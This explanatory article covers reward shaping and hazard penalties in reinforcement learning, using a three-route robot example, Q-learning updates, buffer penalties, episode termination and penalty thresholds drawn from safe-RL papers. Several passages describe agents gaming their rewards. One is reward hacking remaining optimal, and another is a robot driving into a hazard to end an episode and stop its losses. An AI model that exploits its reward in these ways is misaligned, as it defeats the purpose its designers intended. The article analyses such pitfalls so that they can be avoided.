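# Human reward shaping in reinforcement learning: marking dangerous and safe states, and what can go wrong

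## How an operator changes what an agent learns by changing its reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error without being shown the correct actions. After each action, the environment returns a new situation and a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go and backgammon, to control robots, and to refine large language models after their initial training.

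An agent learns from its reward, so a person can change what it learns by changing the reward. Reward shaping does this by adding positive or negative amounts to the reward. The operator, who makes these additions before or during training, might subtract points whenever a cleaning robot rolls up to a staircase, or add points when it returns to its charger. The robot receives only a number, without an explanation, and its learning rule adjusts its behavior to earn more reward.

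### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) defines an MDP by five things: the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The model assumes that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, so the state of a robot that can skid must include its speed as well as its position.

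If there are few states and actions, the rewards fit in a table called the reward matrix, with one entry for each pair of state and action. Abel and colleagues use a small board of cells in which the goal gives +1, pits of lava give −200 and every other cell gives 0. A real robot has too many states for a table, so a function computes the reward from the robot's sensor readings.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent's score for an episode is its return, the sum of the rewards with later ones weighted down:

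G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

An optimal policy has the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. The return is averaged because the same action can lead to different states. A penalty the operator adds is only one term in the sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere in the episode can outweigh it.

### A robot with three routes

Suppose a robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a hazard. It earns 10 at the goal and loses 1 for every step, and γ is 1, so later rewards count in full. It can go straight across the hazard cell, pass beside it with some chance of slipping in, or go the long way around. Slipping in adds no steps.

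| Choice | Steps | Chance of entering the hazard | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route A, across | 3 | certain | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Route B, beside | 5 | 1 in 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Route C, around | 9 | 1 in 100 | 10 − 9 = 1 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | none | 0 |

The reward penalizes the robot for taking time but not for entering the hazard, so the best policy is to cross it. A robot that does so has correctly learned the task that the reward defines.

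Setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic easy and causes no problems here because each route ends after a few steps. In general, though, the choice of γ can change which behaviour is best. With γ = 0.9, the reward of 10 at the end of route C shrinks to about 4.3 while the nine steps still subtract about 6.1, so the return is −1.8 and the robot does better to stay at home than to take the safest route. Discounting also shrinks penalties. With the same γ, a penalty twenty steps further away counts about an eighth as much, and an agent that discounts heavily can walk towards a danger for a long time before the penalty affects its choices.

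### How one penalty changes an earlier decision

The table of routes gives the answer to anyone who knows the whole map. The agent has to find it from experience, and one of the simplest methods for this is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action: the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step it revises one of these estimates:

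Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate that adds the reward to the best return the agent currently expects from s′ onwards, discounted by γ. The bracketed term is the gap between this estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that gap the update closes. In a finite MDP, the estimates converge on the true values of the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks on a suitable schedule.

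Route A takes three steps, from the start to an approach cell, then into the hazard, then to the goal. To keep the example small, we assume that the robot must follow a route to the end once it sets out, so its only choice is at the start. When the robot has finished learning without any penalty, its estimates are 9 for the step out of the hazard (10 for the goal, less 1 for the step), 8 for the step into it, and 7 for choosing route A at the start. Its estimate for route B is 5.

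Now the operator adds a penalty of 20 for entering the hazard. Let α be 0.5. On the next run the robot takes route A as usual, and the first step changes nothing, because the fresh estimate (−1 + 8) equals the old one. The second step takes it into the hazard, and the reward is −1 − 20 = −21. The fresh estimate is −21 + 9 = −12, and the update moves the old estimate halfway towards it:

8 + 0.5 × (−12 − 8) = −2

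The action that led into the hazard has dropped from 8 to −2. The decision to take route A still stands at 7, because the robot updated it before the penalty arrived. So on the following run it takes route A again, and this time the approach cell is worth only −2. The fresh estimate for the decision at the start is −1 − 2 = −3:

7 + 0.5 × (−3 − 7) = 2

Route A is now worth 2 to the robot and route B is worth 5. On the third run it takes route B.

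The operator penalized only the hazard cell and gave no instruction about routes. The penalty still affected a decision two steps earlier because each update uses the estimated value of the next state. But the drop in estimated value moves back only one step per run, so the robot crossed the hazard twice after the penalty was added before it changed course. In a longer corridor, it would have crossed more times.

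If the robot keeps trying every route occasionally, its estimates settle at −13 for route A, 3 for route B and 0.8 for route C. Route B's estimate includes an average loss of 2, from a 1 in 10 chance of slipping and receiving a penalty of 20.

### The shaped reward

Call the original reward R the task reward and the operator's addition F the shaping term. The agent then learns from the shaped reward:

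R′ = R + F

F can depend on the state the agent leaves, the action it takes and the state it reaches. In the example F is −20 when the robot reaches the hazard and 0 otherwise, which gives these entries:

| Step | R | F | R′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start to approach cell (route A) | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Approach cell to hazard (route A) | −1 | −20 | −21 |
| Hazard to goal (route A) | 9 | 0 | 9 |
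| The step past the hazard (route B) | −1 | −2 on average | −3 on average |

The penalty changes only the reward function of the MDP. The agent can enter the hazard as easily as before, but it gets less reward for doing so.

Abel and colleagues put a small program between the agent and its environment that lets a human alter the states the agent observes, the actions that reach the environment, or the rewards that reach the agent. In reward shaping, the program receives a reward r from the environment and passes on r + F, where F is the amount the human adds. The human doesn't need to know how the agent learns, so the same penalty can go to a Q-learner with a table or to a large neural network. But the agent receives only the sum and cannot distinguish the operator's 20 from the environment's 1, so it weighs the 20 against other rewards rather than treating it as a prohibition.

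The penalty of 20 is a hand-written mark, since the operator chose both the state and the number. The alternative is a reward model, a program that learns from human judgements of behaviour to score new behaviour, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train many chatbots. Bahrpeyma (2026) distinguishes the two in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* because this kind of reward model usually replaces R, whereas a shaping term adds to it.

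### Faster learning, or different behaviour

Operators add shaping terms for two quite different reasons, and much of the confusion about what shaping can guarantee comes from mixing them up.

One reason to change the reward is to speed up learning. On a large factory floor, the robot begins by wandering at random. It gets a reward of −1 for every step, whether the step leads towards the goal or away from it, so it can't tell good steps from bad ones until it stumbles on the goal. An operator can help by adding a small reward for each step that brings the robot closer. The operator still wants the policy that is best under the task reward, but wants the robot to find it sooner.

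Most of the theory of shaping addresses the case where an operator adds a reward F to the original reward R during training but still judges the agent by R alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe shaping as additional training rewards that guide the agent, and they identify a form of addition that leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any MDP. Bahrpeyma's review uses a similar setup and reports that there are established answers to whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, but that theorists have made less progress on whether the shaped task is easier.

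The other reason for adding F is to change which behaviour is best. The operator of the three-route robot needs to do this because crossing the hazard is optimal under the task reward. If F preserved the optimal policy, as the classical theory is designed to ensure, the robot would just learn sooner to cross the hazard.

Papers on safe reinforcement learning use penalties in this second way. Ideally, an operator would find the controller with the highest return among those that never enter a set of failure states. Such constrained problems are hard to solve, so designers often drop the constraint and instead subtract a penalty p of their choice from the reward in failure states. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines which values of p make the solution of the penalised problem a solution of the original one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) uses a harsher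 penalty, in which an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there permanently and receives −C at every step from then on. If C is large enough, an optimal policy always takes safe actions where they exist. The three-route robot's penalty is milder because the robot is penalised only once, then leaves the hazard and still collects its 10.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) is the most explicit about the difference between reward terms that change the optimal behavior and those that preserve it. Its agents must steer around obstacles. Under the ordinary reward, the best path passes the obstacle with almost no clearance. The paper adds a position-dependent penalty that begins some distance from the obstacle's surface, so that the best path keeps its distance. It calls this "reward augmentation" because the penalty is meant to change which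 path is best, while "shaping" suggests a term that doesn't.

Few other papers use "reward shaping" so carefully. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes applies the term to arbitrary changes in the reward. *MC-CPO* (2026), which concerns tutoring software, applies it to subtracting learning-related costs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, from a reward for the student's engagement. An operator's penalty on a hazard is the same sort of change. The broad usage is probably too common to resist, and "shaping term" here covers any F. But it can mislead an operator who reads that shaping preserves the optimal policy, subtracts 20 at the hazard, and supposes that the theorem applies.

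Marking a danger doesn't always change the best behaviour. In the lava world of Abel and colleagues, the task reward already includes the −200 for stepping in lava, which far outweighs the goal's reward of 1. An operator's mild warnings near the pits may only help the agent learn sooner what the task reward would have taught it anyway. An operator can find out whether this is the case by checking if the best policy under R already avoids the danger. For the three-route robot it doesn't, and I expect this is usual, since operators mostly add a penalty after the task reward has failed to keep the agent away.

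How the operator should judge the result also depends on the purpose of F. When F is meant to speed up learning, the task return is a fair test, and a robot that ends up with less than 7 has been shaped badly. When F is meant to keep the robot out of the hazard, the task return is misleading, because a robot on route B gets 5 and looks worse than one that crosses the hazard. The shaped return is also a poor measure, because it depends on 20 being the right penalty. The operator has to count how often the robot enters the hazard and consider that count alongside the task return.

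That count can stay above zero even when training has gone perfectly. *MC-CPO* points out that a single number that trades reward against cost doesn't guarantee that costs stay within any limit, and that if the engagement reward is large enough, reward hacking (earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose) can remain the optimal policy. According to *ROSARL* (2023), many designers give unsafe states arbitrary penalties when writing rewards by hand; penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behaviour, and ones that are too large can slow learning. The penalty of 20 moves the robot from route A to route B, where it still slips into the hazard on one trip in ten.

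## Choosing which states to mark, and how

The operator could keep the robot out of the hazard more reliably by raising the penalty, marking other cells, or changing when the penalty applies. To make these options easier to compare, the penalty for entering the hazard is 10 from here on. Route A then returns −3, route B returns 4, route C returns 0.9, and staying at the start still returns 0.

### States, actions and transitions

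The simplest mark is a penalty on a state, so that the robot loses 10 for being in the hazard however it got there. The operator subtracts 10 from every entry in the hazard's row of the reward matrix. The robot receives those rewards when it acts from the hazard, so it is penalized one step after entering. The delay hardly matters unless the episode ends when the robot enters, because then it never acts from the hazard and is never penalized. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* avoids this problem with a permanent penalty.

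A mark on an action penalizes the robot for attempting it, whatever the outcome. Route B has one risky step, past the hazard, where the robot has a 1 in 10 chance of slipping and receiving a penalty of 10, so the average penalty is 1. An operator who knew those odds could put a penalty of 1 on the step itself and remove the penalty for slipping, and the route's average return would still be 4. The robot would then learn about the penalty from every pass, not only from the one in ten when it slips. But this requires the operator to have the odds right. If someone dries the floor and the robot slips less often, the average penalty from a mark on the hazard falls, while a penalty on the action stays at 1 until the operator changes it.

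A mark on a transition depends on both the state the robot leaves and the one it reaches. It lets the operator penalize driving into the hazard from outside but not moving about within it, or penalize crossing a line on a factory floor in one direction only. But the operator has to think of every way into the hazard. A mark on the hazard itself covers entrances nobody thought of, which is a good reason to prefer it when in doubt.

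### Dangers that the operator cannot list

Some states are harmless in themselves but lead to a safety violation whatever the agent does next. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* calls these states irrecoverable. It defines a safety violation as any state in a set that the engineer specifies, and an irrecoverable state as one outside that set from which every possible sequence of actions leads into the set. The paper illustrates this with two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit anyone yet, but one is too close and too fast to stop even if it brakes at once, so it is in an irrecoverable state. The other still has time to slow down.

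Engineers can usually name the violations: a robot hitting itself, a car on the wrong side of the road, a patient's blood glucose spiking. To list the irrecoverable states, they would also have to know how the system moves. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared and a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. At 20 metres per second the car needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the pedestrian, but at 15 metres per second it needs only about 14 metres. On a wet road that halves the braking, the slower car needs about 28 metres and can't stop in time either. An operator who marked every position within 20 metres of a pedestrian would penalise some cars that could stop easily, and would miss a car 24 metres away that was going too fast to stop in time.

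The operator can often mark only the violation and let value learning work out the values of earlier states. Say a collision gives the car a reward of −100, γ is 0.9 and all other rewards are 0. One step before an unavoidable collision, braking and accelerating both lead to the collision, so both are worth −100. One step earlier, accelerating leads to that state and is worth 0.9 × −100 = −90, while braking stops the car and is worth 0. The Q-learning update uses the highest value available in the next state, so states further back inherit the 0. The penalty therefore spreads back through states where the collision is unavoidable and stops at the first state where the car can still avoid it.

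*Safe Value Functions* proves a general version of this for systems without randomness. If the penalty is large enough, and failure follows within a bounded time once it is unavoidable, every irrecoverable state has a lower value than every recoverable one. An engineer can then find the boundary by picking a threshold between the two groups' values. The penalty doesn't change the values of recoverable states.

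Discounting weakens this effect when the violation is many steps ahead. Randomness complicates the definition of an irrecoverable state, because an agent may still avoid a disaster that is likely but not certain. An appendix to *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* therefore calls a state p-irrecoverable if the probability of a violation is at least p whatever the agent does. The three-route robot must finish any route it starts, so the approach cell on route A is irrecoverable, and the cell before the risky step on route B is 0.1-irrecoverable.

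### Starting the penalty before the hazard

Values learned this way include no penalty for being in the last recoverable state. If a robot is penalized for each step but not for coming close to danger, its best path runs right along the edge of the danger. An operator who wants a buffer zone has to mark some states that are neither dangerous nor irrecoverable.

With the hazard penalty at 10, route B returns 4 and route C returns 0.9. Route B passes through a cell beside the hazard and route C doesn't, so the operator can make the robot prefer route C by putting a penalty of more than 3.1 on that cell. With a penalty of 3, route B returns 1 and the robot still takes it. With a penalty of 4, route B returns 0 and the robot takes route C, which cuts its chance of entering the hazard from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100. But if the buffer were wide enough to include a cell of route C as well, a penalty of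 4 there would reduce that route's return to −3.1. The best route would then be B, which returns 0 and is no better than staying at home.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* tests a buffer on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a goal past two pillars. The arm can't sense the pillars, but they stand in nearly the same places every time, so it can learn from its rewards where to go. It pays 0.05 for every step and another 0.2 for each step inside a pillar. The buffer adds a charge at each step within 8 centimetres of a pillar's surface:

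charge = 1.5 × ((8 − d) / 8)²

Here d is the distance from the surface in centimetres. The penalty is 1.5 at the surface, about 0.4 at 4 centimetres and 0 at 8. All the arms trained with pillars 3 centimetres in radius and then faced pillars of up to 5.5 centimetres. "Safe success" in the table means reaching the goal without a collision.

| Reward | Clearance in training | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
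| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No buffer | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| No buffer, collision penalty × 25 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| No buffer, collision penalty × 50 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
| Buffer | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The buffer makes no significant difference to safe success when the pillars are the size used in training, but it helps when they are larger. The arm can't see the change in size, so it follows the same path as before, with less clearance. An arm that learned to pass a centimetre from the surface now hits it.

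The buffer charge also applies inside the pillars, so it might have worked just by increasing the total penalty for collisions. The rows with larger collision penalties test this explanation. Raising the collision penalty did much less than adding the buffer charge. A collision penalty is the same at 1 millimetre from the pillar as at 10 centimetres, so it gives the arm little reason to keep its distance once it has stopped colliding. The experiment tried only these two larger penalties at full scale, and a still larger one might do better.

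The buffer made paths about 19% longer, and the arm failed to reach about 6% of the goals even at the training size. The results also depended on the settings. A 4-centimetre buffer gave about 25 millimetres of clearance and 53% safe success with the largest pillars. Doubling the weight from 1.5 to 3 widened the clearance to 68 millimetres, but in 3 of 10 training runs the arm never learned to reach the goal.

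The penalty can also rise more steeply near contact. Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*, use a penalty that is zero beyond a chosen distance and proportional to 1/(d + ε) within it, where d is the distance and ε is a small number that keeps the penalty finite at contact. Halving the distance roughly doubles the penalty. Their distance-based rewards also include a smaller bonus for moving away from obstacles. They trained a robot arm to push a moving cube past obstacles and to remove a bar from a moving conveyor. In simulation, the full method collided in 5% of cube runs and 1% of bar runs, compared with 12% and 7% without the distance-based rewards. The full method also completed the tasks more often, in 89% of cube runs and 98% of bar runs, compared with 79% and 90%.

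A low collision rate alone would have been misleading in this comparison. One of the other methods collided in only 3% of the cube runs but completed the task in only 5%. On the real arm, it avoided the crowded areas and removed no bars in ten attempts.

### Paying once or at every step

The hazard in the three-route example is a single cell, so a penalty on entry and a penalty per step have the same effect. They differ when the hazard is larger, say four cells across. If the robot receives a penalty of 10 on entry and nothing afterwards, it has no further reason to leave once inside, and it will drive through the remaining cells if that is the shorter way to the goal. If it receives a penalty of 2.5 for each step inside, the total for a full crossing is still 10, but the robot can reduce it by getting out early. The weakness of the per-step penalty is that the robot loses only 2.5 for clipping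 a corner.

The penalty should apply once, on entry, if the harm happens once, such as setting off an alarm, and at every step if the harm builds up, such as overheating. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) counts entries when ranking paths by safety, so a path through several adjacent cells with the same label counts as one violation. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which trains a controller to catch and steady a tumbling object, instead checks its constraints at every step. If only the episode's total were limited, the controller could offset a brief, hard knock on contact with gentle behaviour elsewhere.

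### Ending the episode

Many designers end the episode at the first violation. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) gives two reasons for doing this. Cutting bad attempts short speeds up learning, and the agent doesn't need to learn what to do after a violation because an ideal policy never breaks the constraints.

Ending the episode also takes away any reward still to come, which deters the agent only if that reward is positive overall. Suppose the three-route robot receives no penalty for entering the hazard, but its episode ends there. Route A now returns −2, because the robot takes two steps and never collects its 10. If the slip on route B happens at the third step, the route's expected return is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−3) = 4.2. The robot chooses route B, much as it did with a penalty of 10.

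Suppose instead that the operator gives no bonus at the goal and subtracts 1 for every step until the episode ends, even if the robot stands still, which is a common way to encourage speed. The robot loses 2 on route A if the hazard ends the episode, about 4.8 on route B and about 9 on route C, while a robot that stays at the start keeps losing 1 per step. The best policy is to drive into the hazard to stop the losses. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) warns of the same problem with motors that shut down when they exceed their limits. A final penalty of zero is enough when rewards are positive, since the agent can do no worse than earn nothing. With negative rewards, the agent may exceed the limits to end the episode unless the final penalty outweighs the losses it avoids.

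Something similar may have happened in early runs of the pillar experiment. When collisions ended the episode, the arm without a buffer collided every time. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* reports this as a failure to learn, and in its main runs the arm can pass through the pillars. The arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so an arm that hadn't yet found the goal could probably lose less by colliding early, though the paper doesn't test this.

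Ending every episode at the first violation also prevents an agent from learning how to recover from one, according to *CaT* ("constraints as terminations", 2024), which trains legged robots. *CaT* replaces the certain ending with a probability of termination that grows with the size of the violation. The simulated robot carries on walking, but the learning rule treats its future rewards as lost with that probability, so larger violations reduce the expected reward more. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* uses the same method and sets a maximum probability for each constraint: 1 for hard constraints, and less for soft ones that the agent may break while it learns.

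*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that, under this method, the termination probability shrinks penalties by the same factor as rewards. If a violation carries a 0.75 chance of termination, a penalty of 4 for jerky movement counts as only 1 at that step, and if termination is certain, it counts as 0. A robot can therefore reduce its penalties by breaking a constraint. To ensure that a violation can only lower the return, the paper makes every reward term zero or positive, so the robot earns a bounded reward for smooth movement instead of a penalty for jerky movement.

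### Rewarding safety, or replacing the task reward

When every episode has the same length, a reward of 1 for each safe step favours the same policies as a penalty of 1 for each dangerous step, because the two rewards differ by a constant. The three routes here differ in length. With a reward of 2 for every step that ends outside the hazard, route C would return about 19 and route B about 15, partly because route C is longer. A robot that wandered forever would gain a net 1 per step and eventually exceed both. Standard simulated walking tasks often include a reward of this kind, an "alive bonus" for each step on which the robot hasn't fallen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* removed this bonus from its tests so that the task reward wouldn't already contain the safety goal.

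An operator might also drop the task reward and keep only the penalties. With a penalty of 10 for the hazard, route B returns −1, route C returns −0.1 and staying at the start returns 0, so the robot stays at the start. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found the same problem in a simulated spacecraft landing. A simulated supervisor stopped the craft whenever it descended too fast near the ground, and the learner's only reward was −1 for each stop. It learned to stay away from the ground. Penalties rule out some behaviour, but many useless policies never incur one. Pronovost and colleagues got successful landings by starting from an earlier, imperfect policy and penalising the learner for departing from it, so that the earlier policy provided the missing information about the task.

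Cancelling the reward at a violation, by multiplying it by 0, lies between adding to the reward and replacing it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) identifies two faults in this method. First, cancelling a negative reward benefits the agent. The three-route robot would no longer lose 1 on the step into the hazard, so route A would return 8 instead of 7. Second, two violations at once count no more than one.

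The same paper also advises against subtracting a penalty for violations, because if rewards have no upper limit, the agent may find one large enough to justify the violation. Its method instead estimates future reward and future violations separately. The objection to penalties is sound for unbounded rewards but weaker for a robot that can earn a reward of at most 10. For such a robot, subtracting a penalty from the task reward is usually the better choice.

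### Grades of danger

Operators usually consider some dangers worse than others, and a robot may have to choose between driving through a puddle and driving near a staircase. Leahy and colleagues set a scale of penalties by multiplying the penalty for an ordinary step by a number C one or more times. The last column below assumes a step penalty of 0.1 and a C of 20.

| Behaviour | Penalty | Example |
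| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step | step cost | 0.1 |
| Passing through an undesirable region | C × step cost | 2 |
| Passing through a region of the worst kind | C² × step cost | 40 |
| Stopping in an undesirable place | C² × step cost | 40 |
| Stopping in the worst kind of place | C³ × step cost | 800 |

When actions have deterministic results, C is the number of extra steps the agent will take to avoid one undesirable region. If C is 20, the agent will also pass through up to 20 undesirable regions to avoid one region of the worst kind. The operator can therefore choose C by deciding how long a detour is worth making.

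The rule needs care when results are uncertain. The three-route robot loses 1 per step and 10 in the hazard, so it would take a detour of up to ten steps to avoid a certain crossing. It would take at most one extra step to avoid the 1 in 10 risk on route B. Route C takes four extra steps, so the robot stays on route B until the operator adds a penalty for the cell beside the hazard.

Steep scales also make training harder. Leahy and colleagues found that policies had more trouble converging with the penalties, partly because an agent that is still exploring collects very negative rewards. They added the penalties only after the agent could reach its goals.

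C depends on the map, since the operator has to know how long the detours are. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2024) propose a reward structure that doesn't depend on the environment, for tasks where the agent must reach good states and avoid bad ones. They prefer one policy to another if it reaches the good states sooner and with higher probability and stays out of the bad ones for longer. They prove that their tiers of reward always lead to a Pareto-optimal policy, one that no other policy beats by this standard.

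The standard leaves some pairs of policies unranked. For example, route B reaches the goal sooner than route C but enters the hazard more often, so neither ranks above the other. An operator who wants route C still has to decide how many extra steps avoiding a slip is worth.

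## How large a penalty must be

A penalty puts a price on entering the hazard, and for the three-route robot the operator can work out which price leads to which route. Call the penalty p. The returns are then:

| Choice | Shaped return | Best when p is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route A, across | 7 − p | below about 2.2 |
| Route B, beside | 5 − 0.1p | about 2.2 to 44.4 |
| Route C, around | 1 − 0.01p | about 44.4 to 100 |
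| Stay at the start | 0 | above 100 |

The earlier penalties of 20 and 10 both fall between 2.2 and 44.4, which is why both led to route B.

Each threshold comes from comparing two neighbouring rows. Route B earns 2 less than route A in task reward and lowers the chance of entering the hazard by 0.9. The robot prefers it once 0.9p exceeds 2, so p must exceed about 2.2. Route C earns another 4 less and lowers the chance by only 0.09, which gives 44.4. The general rule is:

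p > (task return lost by choosing the safer route) / (reduction in the probability of harm)

Staying at the start also counts as a safer route. It gives up the remaining 1 unit of task return to remove the remaining 0.01 of risk, so the robot will not attempt the task once the penalty p exceeds 100.

The penalty must be large enough to make route C score better than every riskier route, so adding a route can raise the penalty required. If route B were closed, a penalty of 6.1 would be enough to move the robot from A to C, because C earns 6 less reward than A before the penalty and lowers the risk by 0.99. With route B open, the operator needs a penalty of 44.4, although neither the hazard nor route C has changed. A penalty that an operator tunes on one map can therefore be too small on another map with a slightly risky shortcut.

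Sometimes no penalty on the hazard will make the robot take the route the operator wants. Suppose drying the floor cuts the chance of slipping on route B from 1 in 10 to 1 in 25. Route C is now better than route B only when p exceeds 133, but at 125 the robot already does better by staying at the start than by taking either route. As the operator raises the penalty, the robot therefore switches from route B to staying at the start, without ever taking route C. To get route C, the operator has to mark something else, such as the cell beside the hazard.

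### A penalty that works for any task reward

Operators rarely have a table of routes and risks. They may still know the highest and lowest reward the agent can get in one step, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a sufficient penalty from those two numbers and a third, H. This is the longest time, in steps, that a violation can take to arrive once it has become unavoidable. The derivation assumes that actions have no random effects, and it uses the paper's permanent penalty of −C per step. (This C is a penalty and has nothing to do with route C.)

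The proof compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent collects at most r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. With discounting, this adds up to

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, and even if it gets the lowest reward every time, its return is r_min / (1 − γ). The unsafe action is always worse if the first quantity is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and rearranging gives the condition:

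C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.106 when H is 10 and about 1.73 when H is 100. These numbers look small because the agent receives the penalty at every step for ever. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of equal penalties is equivalent to a single penalty 100 times as large, so 0.106 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6, and 1.73 to about 173. An operator who applied the 0.106 penalty only once would make it a hundred times too small.

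The condition also depends on whether the ordinary rewards are positive or negative. If they run from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, C must exceed 1.106 when H is 10. With C at 0.106, the agent could lose less reward by committing a violation, like the robot that drove into the hazard to end its episode.

H counts steps, so it depends on how often the agent acts. A car that brakes from 20 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop, and an unavoidable collision must happen within that time. If the car makes ten decisions a second, H is 25 and C must exceed about 0.29. If it makes a hundred, H is 250 and C must exceed about 11.3, because an agent with the same γ per step now discounts ten times as fast per second. Raising γ to 0.999 lowers the threshold to about 0.28. A short-sighted agent needs a very large penalty. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, C must exceed 37,000.

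In the paper's experiments, the agent recomputed C after each episode from the highest and lowest rewards it had seen, with γ at 0.99. The experimenters had to choose H themselves, and of the two values they tried, 10 worked slightly better than 5. If the true delay is longer than the chosen H, the guarantee does not hold.

*Safe Value Functions* reaches a similar result for a penalty that the agent receives only once, after which it receives no more reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, its formula gives a threshold of about 12.7 when failure takes at most 10 steps and about 177 when it takes at most 100. These values are close to the one-time penalties of 10.6 and 173 above. The threshold again grows exponentially with the delay. The paper recommends penalizing the earliest state that makes failure certain, if the operator can identify it, because the penalty then comes after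 fewer steps.

Both formulas give a penalty large enough for the worst case, and a particular task may need a much smaller one. *Safe Value Functions* shows how much this depends on the other rewards, using a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. When the satellite gets 1 for resting at its target orbit and 0 everywhere else, any penalty above zero is enough, because a satellite that is about to crash cannot collect the reward. When it gets 1 for being near the target distance at any speed, the required penalty is 111, since the satellite can now collect reward while passing the target too fast to recover. Subtracting reward for high speed and fuel use instead makes some safe states unattractive, and the required penalty rises to 136. If only an enormous penalty works, the operator should probably check whether the agent can collect the task reward on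 its way to failure.

In these deterministic tasks, a penalty far above the threshold doesn't change the best policy, because that policy never incurs it. But all of the three-route robot's routes carry some risk, so raising p lowers the return of every route, and a large enough p makes the robot stay at home. *Safe Value Functions* predicts that penalties will harm performance in random environments where no policy is certain to avoid failure.

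### Agents that choose partly at random

Randomness in the agent's own choices also weakens the guarantee. To encourage exploration, many training algorithms add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the agent's choices are. The resulting policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(Q/T), where Q is the action's value and T, called the temperature, controls the size of the bonus. The policy therefore never rules out an action completely.

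In a state with one safe action worth 0 and one unsafe action worth −10, the agent picks the unsafe action about once in 22,000 times at a temperature of 1, and about once in 8 at a temperature of 5. To keep the frequency below 1 in 1,000, the penalty must be at least about 6.9 times the temperature.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves the general version for deterministic environments. No finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. But for any tolerance above zero, a large enough penalty keeps the probability of each action that gives up safety below the tolerance, and brings the rest of the policy arbitrarily close to the best safe one. If the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is safe. Engineers often deploy a version of the policy that always takes this action, so they can train with randomness and remove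 it afterwards.

In a grid world with a cliff, raising the temperature while keeping the penalty fixed eventually made the policy less safe. But when the penalty was large enough, a higher temperature moved the agent's usual path away from the edge. An agent beside the cliff has fewer safe actions to choose from, so it receives a smaller entropy bonus there. The agent therefore keeps some of the distance from the edge that a buffer penalty would create, without the operator having to mark a buffer.

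Massiani and colleagues tested the same effect on a simulated pendulum that received a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees and earned reward for leaning towards 40 degrees, an angle from which its motor couldn't pull it back. Agents trained at higher temperatures held the pendulum closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances. Higher temperatures also made a one-legged hopping robot with a penalty of 500 for unhealthy states more robust, but it hopped more slowly, and some training runs produced a robot that stood still and collected the reward for staying healthy.

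### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* looks for a penalty threshold in environments where the agent may be unable to avoid danger completely. It defines a safe policy as one that minimizes the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The threshold, called the Minmax penalty, is the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policies safe in this sense, whatever the task rewards are.

Its bound uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the expected number of steps to an end state under the slowest policy that is sure to reach one. The controllability is the smallest difference between any two policies in the probability of ending safely, leaving out ties. The operator replaces the reward for entering an unsafe state with something lower than

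(r_min − r_max) × diameter / controllability

This is the rule for the three routes, with worst-case values in both parts of the fraction. The numerator is the most return the agent could lose by acting safely, and the denominator is the smallest reduction in risk that acting safely could bring.

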